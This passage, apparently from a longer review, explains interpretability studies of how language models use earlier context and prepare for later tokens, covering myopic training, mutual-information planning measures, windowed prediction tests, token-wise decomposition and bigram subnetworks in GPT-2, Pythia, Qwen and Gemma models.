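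When a language model processes "take a walk", its computation at "take" affects its prediction of "a" and, through attention, can also affect its prediction of "walk" one position later. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at "take" to improve both predictions. Wu and colleagues also trained models with a method they call myopic training, which adjusts that computation only to improve the prediction of "a". The model can still use the state at "take" when predicting "walk", but training doesn't adjust that state to help with that prediction.

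The researchers first confirmed that the method could detect pre-caching when a task required it. The model received a series of random numbers and sometimes had to apply a function to each of the previous ten and output the sum. Calculating the function for each number as it arrived was much easier than calculating all ten at the end, but didn't help with the current output. When the sum was required at 30% of positions, the normally trained model had a loss of 0.003. The myopic model's loss was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 that a model would get by always answering zero.

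The results were very different with ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture on 64-token passages. One of them could not use any token before the current one, so it had the same information as forward transitional probability (FTP).

| Model | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Current token only | 5.33 |

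Access to earlier tokens reduced the loss by 2.05 with normal training and by 1.93, about 94% as much, with myopic training. Most of the information a small model uses from earlier positions seems to be there already because it helped with prediction at those positions.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether normal training makes a model's current prediction worse in order to improve later ones. They trained another model to predict only the next token, using earlier hidden states from the normally trained model. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the normal model's, which suggests that preparing for later tokens made the normal model's current prediction only slightly worse.

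When the small GPT-2 integrates "walk" with "take a", most of that computation seems to help with the very next prediction. This result is more specific than the argument from training in surprisal theory, which implies only that integration should help with some later prediction.

Pre-caching became more important in larger models. Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and myopic training hurt performance more in the larger ones. But these models had already completed normal training before they received further training of one kind or the other. Some of the drop in performance may have come from having to undo what they had learned, which could be harder in a larger model.

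*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines the question in Gemma 2, a newer model family. It divides hidden states into features, directions that carry particular information, and estimates how far training shaped each one for later tokens. It then uses linear maps to predict tokens further ahead from the same hidden states. At every distance tested, the maps relied less on features shaped for later tokens than on those that served the next prediction. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation of look-ahead, in which information useful for predicting the next token also happens to help predict later ones.

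This result doesn't show that pre-caching is rare in Gemma 2. A model might compute an intermediate result in advance that is useful later but doesn't identify any later word. The function values in the number task are an example, and they would be of little use to a linear map trained to predict upcoming words.

### Planning over longer distances

Language models can learn to look further ahead when a task requires it. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial tasks and on web text, and measured how much information a model's processing of a prompt shared with its later states.

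Hidden states contain too many numbers to compare directly. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to replace each large set of hidden states with one code from a fixed list. They counted how often each code for the prompt occurred with each code for a later state, then calculated the mutual information between them:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two codes, so mutual information is the average PMI. Mutual information of zero means that the prompt's code gives no information about the later code. The researchers compared values only within each experiment, because their absolute size depends on how the codes compress the states.

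In one task, the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar with mostly local rules. Shared information was highest for the first token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. In another task, the models received a list of connections between numbered points and had to produce a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Shared information stayed high for later steps, and on short routes it was higher for the second point after the start than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may have worked backwards from the goal.

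Each route-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy. On short routes, the model's processing of the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route it did not choose as with the decoy. On long routes, the ratio was 1.45, and the model found a correct route 60% of the time. Training the model to predict several tokens at once raised the long-route figures to 1.82 and 85%, but lowered both the ratio and the accuracy on short routes.

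The comparison with the decoy is the stronger evidence that the models tracked more than one solution. High shared information with later steps is weaker evidence because the connections in the prompt already determine which routes are correct, so even a compressed copy of the prompt would share information with those steps. In the same way, a recording of speech shares information with upcoming words. Repeating the analysis on an untrained model, or on the prompt's input vectors alone, would show how much the trained model adds.

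Ustaomeroglu and colleagues developed their measure partly because they distrust probes, which are small models trained to read information from hidden states. The linear maps fitted to GPT-J, to the models that chose articles and to Gemma 2 are all probes. A probe can learn for itself which word usually follows, as a decoder could with "Sherlock" and "Holmes". Its results also depend on its size and the amount of data it receives.

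A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Showing this requires an intervention, such as changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes as expected. A probe may also miss information that is present, because it is in a form the probe cannot read. Pal and colleagues recovered much more with their trained prompt than with linear maps, although some of the difference came from the extra tokens the model received. The coding method of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoids training a network to find a particular answer, but it compresses the states, which can discard information that the model uses.

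### How much context affects the output

The loss figures from myopic training show that a model restricted to the current word predicts much worse than one with access to earlier words, but not which earlier words matter. Liu and Ding (2025) measured this in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, using what they call a windowed prediction test.

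A model predicts the next word from 100 words of context, then predicts it again with only the last 1 to 20 words intact. Researchers remove the earlier words, shuffle them or replace them with random ones. If the two predictions are nearly the same, the earlier words contributed little.

To compare the predictions, Liu and Ding used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each set of probabilities, P and Q, with their average, M, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence D that appears in Levy's proof:

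JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

If the full context gives "walk" a probability of 0.9 and "break" 0.1, and the window alone gives each 0.5, the average probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The full-context prediction diverges from this average by about 0.17 bits and the window prediction by about 0.13, so the mean divergence is about 0.15 bits. The measure ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 bit for predictions with no words in common.

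For GPT-2 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the divergence fell quickly as the window grew, then more slowly. In both English and Chinese, it also dropped sharply once the window reached the start of the current sentence. For example, if the next word was the eleventh in its sentence, adding the first word to the window reduced the divergence more than the general trend would predict. A GPT-2 with random parameters showed no such drop, so the models had learned it from text.

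Punctuation caused most of this effect. When Liu and Ding removed the last punctuation mark from the input, the drop nearly disappeared. When they kept the punctuation but made the sentences meaningless by replacing the nouns and verbs, the drop shrank but remained. Commas before words such as "and" or "but" had a clear effect in Chinese. In English, the effect was weak for Qwen2.5 and absent for GPT-2.

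Liu and Ding conclude that sentence boundaries control how the models integrate information. A full stop may instead improve prediction by marking where the sentence starts. When random words precede a fragment such as "boy went outside to fly", it is unclear which of them belong to the sentence. The full stop removes this ambiguity, so prediction could improve sharply at the boundary even if the model combined words in the same way on both sides of it.

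A version of the test with 100 Chinese speakers also found an effect of the sentence boundary, but a weaker one. Their responses changed most when the window was still one word short of the whole sentence, perhaps because people could work out where the sentence began. Unlike reading times, the test measures the same thing in people and models: how their continuations change when they lose part of the context.

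The web-text analysis by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that recent context matters most. They divided the text before a prediction into blocks of 16 tokens. The last block shared the most information with the state that determined the next token, and much of that information came from the final position alone. Earlier blocks still shared some information, so the model had not discarded them.

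*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) presents a method that identifies the contribution of a single word, which neither of the previous methods does. It splits the final hidden state into a sum of vectors, one for each input token. The split is exact for nearly all current transformers. To measure how much "take" contributes to the prediction of "walk", a researcher subtracts the vector for "take" from the sum and recalculates the probability of "walk". If the probability falls from 0.05 to 0.002 (invented figures), "take" contributed a great deal.

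The decomposition takes only one pass through the model, so it uses the attention weights calculated with "take" present. Deleting "take" and running the model again, as in the windowed test, could change those weights and give a different answer. The decomposition therefore measures how much a word contributed in that pass, while the windowed test measures how well the model predicts without the word.

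Oh and Schuler found that the words that contributed most to a prediction were mainly those that often occur with the predicted word, a relationship called collocation. Words linked to the predicted word by grammar or by reference to the same person or thing came next. When the researchers used their measure to identify these grammatical and referential links, collocation and repeated words explained most of the measure's success.

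This fits the close match between models' output and simple word statistics, but it doesn't favour FTP over BTP, because both contain the same PMI, a measure of collocational association.

### Isolating a part that outputs FTP

A correlation with FTP cannot show that a model contains a part that computes FTP. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for such a part directly in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They searched for a small set of parameters that, with all the others set to zero, would make the model output bigram probabilities, which are FTPs for tokens.

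The search keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains a mask, with one value for each parameter. At first, each value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the search can adjust it gradually. By the end, nearly every value is close to 0 or 1, which means that the search has removed the parameter or kept it. Training minimises the following quantity:

loss = mismatch with bigram probabilities + λ × share of parameters kept

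A larger λ forces the search to keep fewer parameters. The mask does not cover the embedding and unembedding matrices or the parameters that rescale hidden states between steps.

The resulting subnetworks match bigram surprisal far more closely than the complete models do.

| Model | Correlation with bigram surprisal: best subnetwork | Correlation with bigram surprisal: complete model |
|---|---|---|
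| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.964 | 0.690 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.987 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.986 | 0.583 |

About 10 million parameters were enough for a near-maximal match to bigram predictions, regardless of model size. In the largest Pythia model, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters still reached a correlation of 0.959. The first layer's feedforward network contained more of the selected parameters than any other part of the model. Attention contributed relatively few, as expected, since a bigram prediction depends only on the current word.

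A good match to bigram probabilities would be weak evidence on its own, because a search through millions of parameters might find a subnetwork that produces them but that the model never uses. Chang and Bergen found that the search can partly succeed even in a model with random parameters, particularly after they add embedding matrices from a trained model. They therefore removed the subnetworks from the trained models to test whether the models relied on them.

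Removing the bigram subnetwork made the models' predictions much worse, and the text they generated repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random parameters from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also searched, without reference to bigrams, for a small subnetwork that best reproduced the full model's output. In the largest Pythia model, this subnetwork contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork's parameters, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

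These results support a causal claim about FTP. The models contain a small set of parameters that is enough to output FTP, and they depend on those parameters to predict text. The models' output could correlate with FTP even if neither were true.

The results don't show that the model first calculates FTP and then adjusts it for the rest of the context. If removing the subnetwork took away only bigram information, the model should still be able to make some use of earlier words. The repeated tokens suggest that the removal did much wider damage. The same parameters may prepare every token for the later layers, and the model may produce bigram probabilities when nothing else modifies that preparation.

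Measurements of the hidden states support this interpretation. Chang and Bergen estimated how much rotation would turn each layer's states into the model's input vectors or its final states. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the typical angle to the input vectors from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the angle to the final states from 71 to 46 degrees. Most of the change from representing the current token to representing the next one therefore happens very early. The bigram subnetworks reproduced this change, but random subnetworks of the same size mostly did not.

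The early rotation also occurs in Pythia, which supports the suspicion that its first layers already contain information about the next token in a form the logit lens cannot decode.

The subnetworks also persist beyond the early stage of training in which a model's output most resembles bigram probabilities. In the largest Pythia model, the subnetwork matched bigram probabilities most closely more than 2,000 training steps after the complete model did. The subnetwork's match was still high at the end of training, when the complete model's output had moved well away from FTP. A falling correlation with FTP is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped using what it learned about word pairs.

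Researchers could use the same method to test BTP by searching for parameters that make the model's output at "walk" match the probabilities of the words that might have come before it. Finding such a subnetwork would mean little unless they also tested the model with it removed. If removal made the model worse at combining "walk" with "take a" but didn't harm its predictions from "walk" by itself, that would be evidence that the model uses backward associations for integration. The researchers would need to exclude parameters that also belong to the bigram subnetwork, since removing those would impair almost everything the model does.

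### Model size

Many of these results come from small or older models.

| Test | Models | Largest model, in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transplanted hidden states | GPT-J | 6 billion |
| Choice of article | Llama, Qwen, Gemma and others | 70 billion |
| Myopic training | GPT-2 and Pythia | 2.8 billion |
| Shared information with later states | Models trained for the study | 0.3 billion |
| Windowed prediction | GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 | 72 billion |
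| Bigram subnetworks | GPT-2 and Pythia | 1 billion |

The sentence-boundary effect and the look-ahead before articles have the best support across model sizes. Liu and Ding found that the boundary effect differed little among six sizes of Qwen2.5 and changed little when they extended the context from 100 to 1,000 words. Kim and Lee found similar look-ahead in a model more than twenty times larger than those in their main experiment.

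Small models were found to do little to prepare for later words, but this finding is the least safe to extend to current systems. Myopic training already hurt performance more in the larger Pythia models, and larger models have more capacity to spare for work that does not help immediately. The route-finding results also suggest that the amount of look-ahead depends on the task. A large model trained on mathematics and programming may therefore prepare much further ahead than the small GPT-2 did on passages of 64 tokens.
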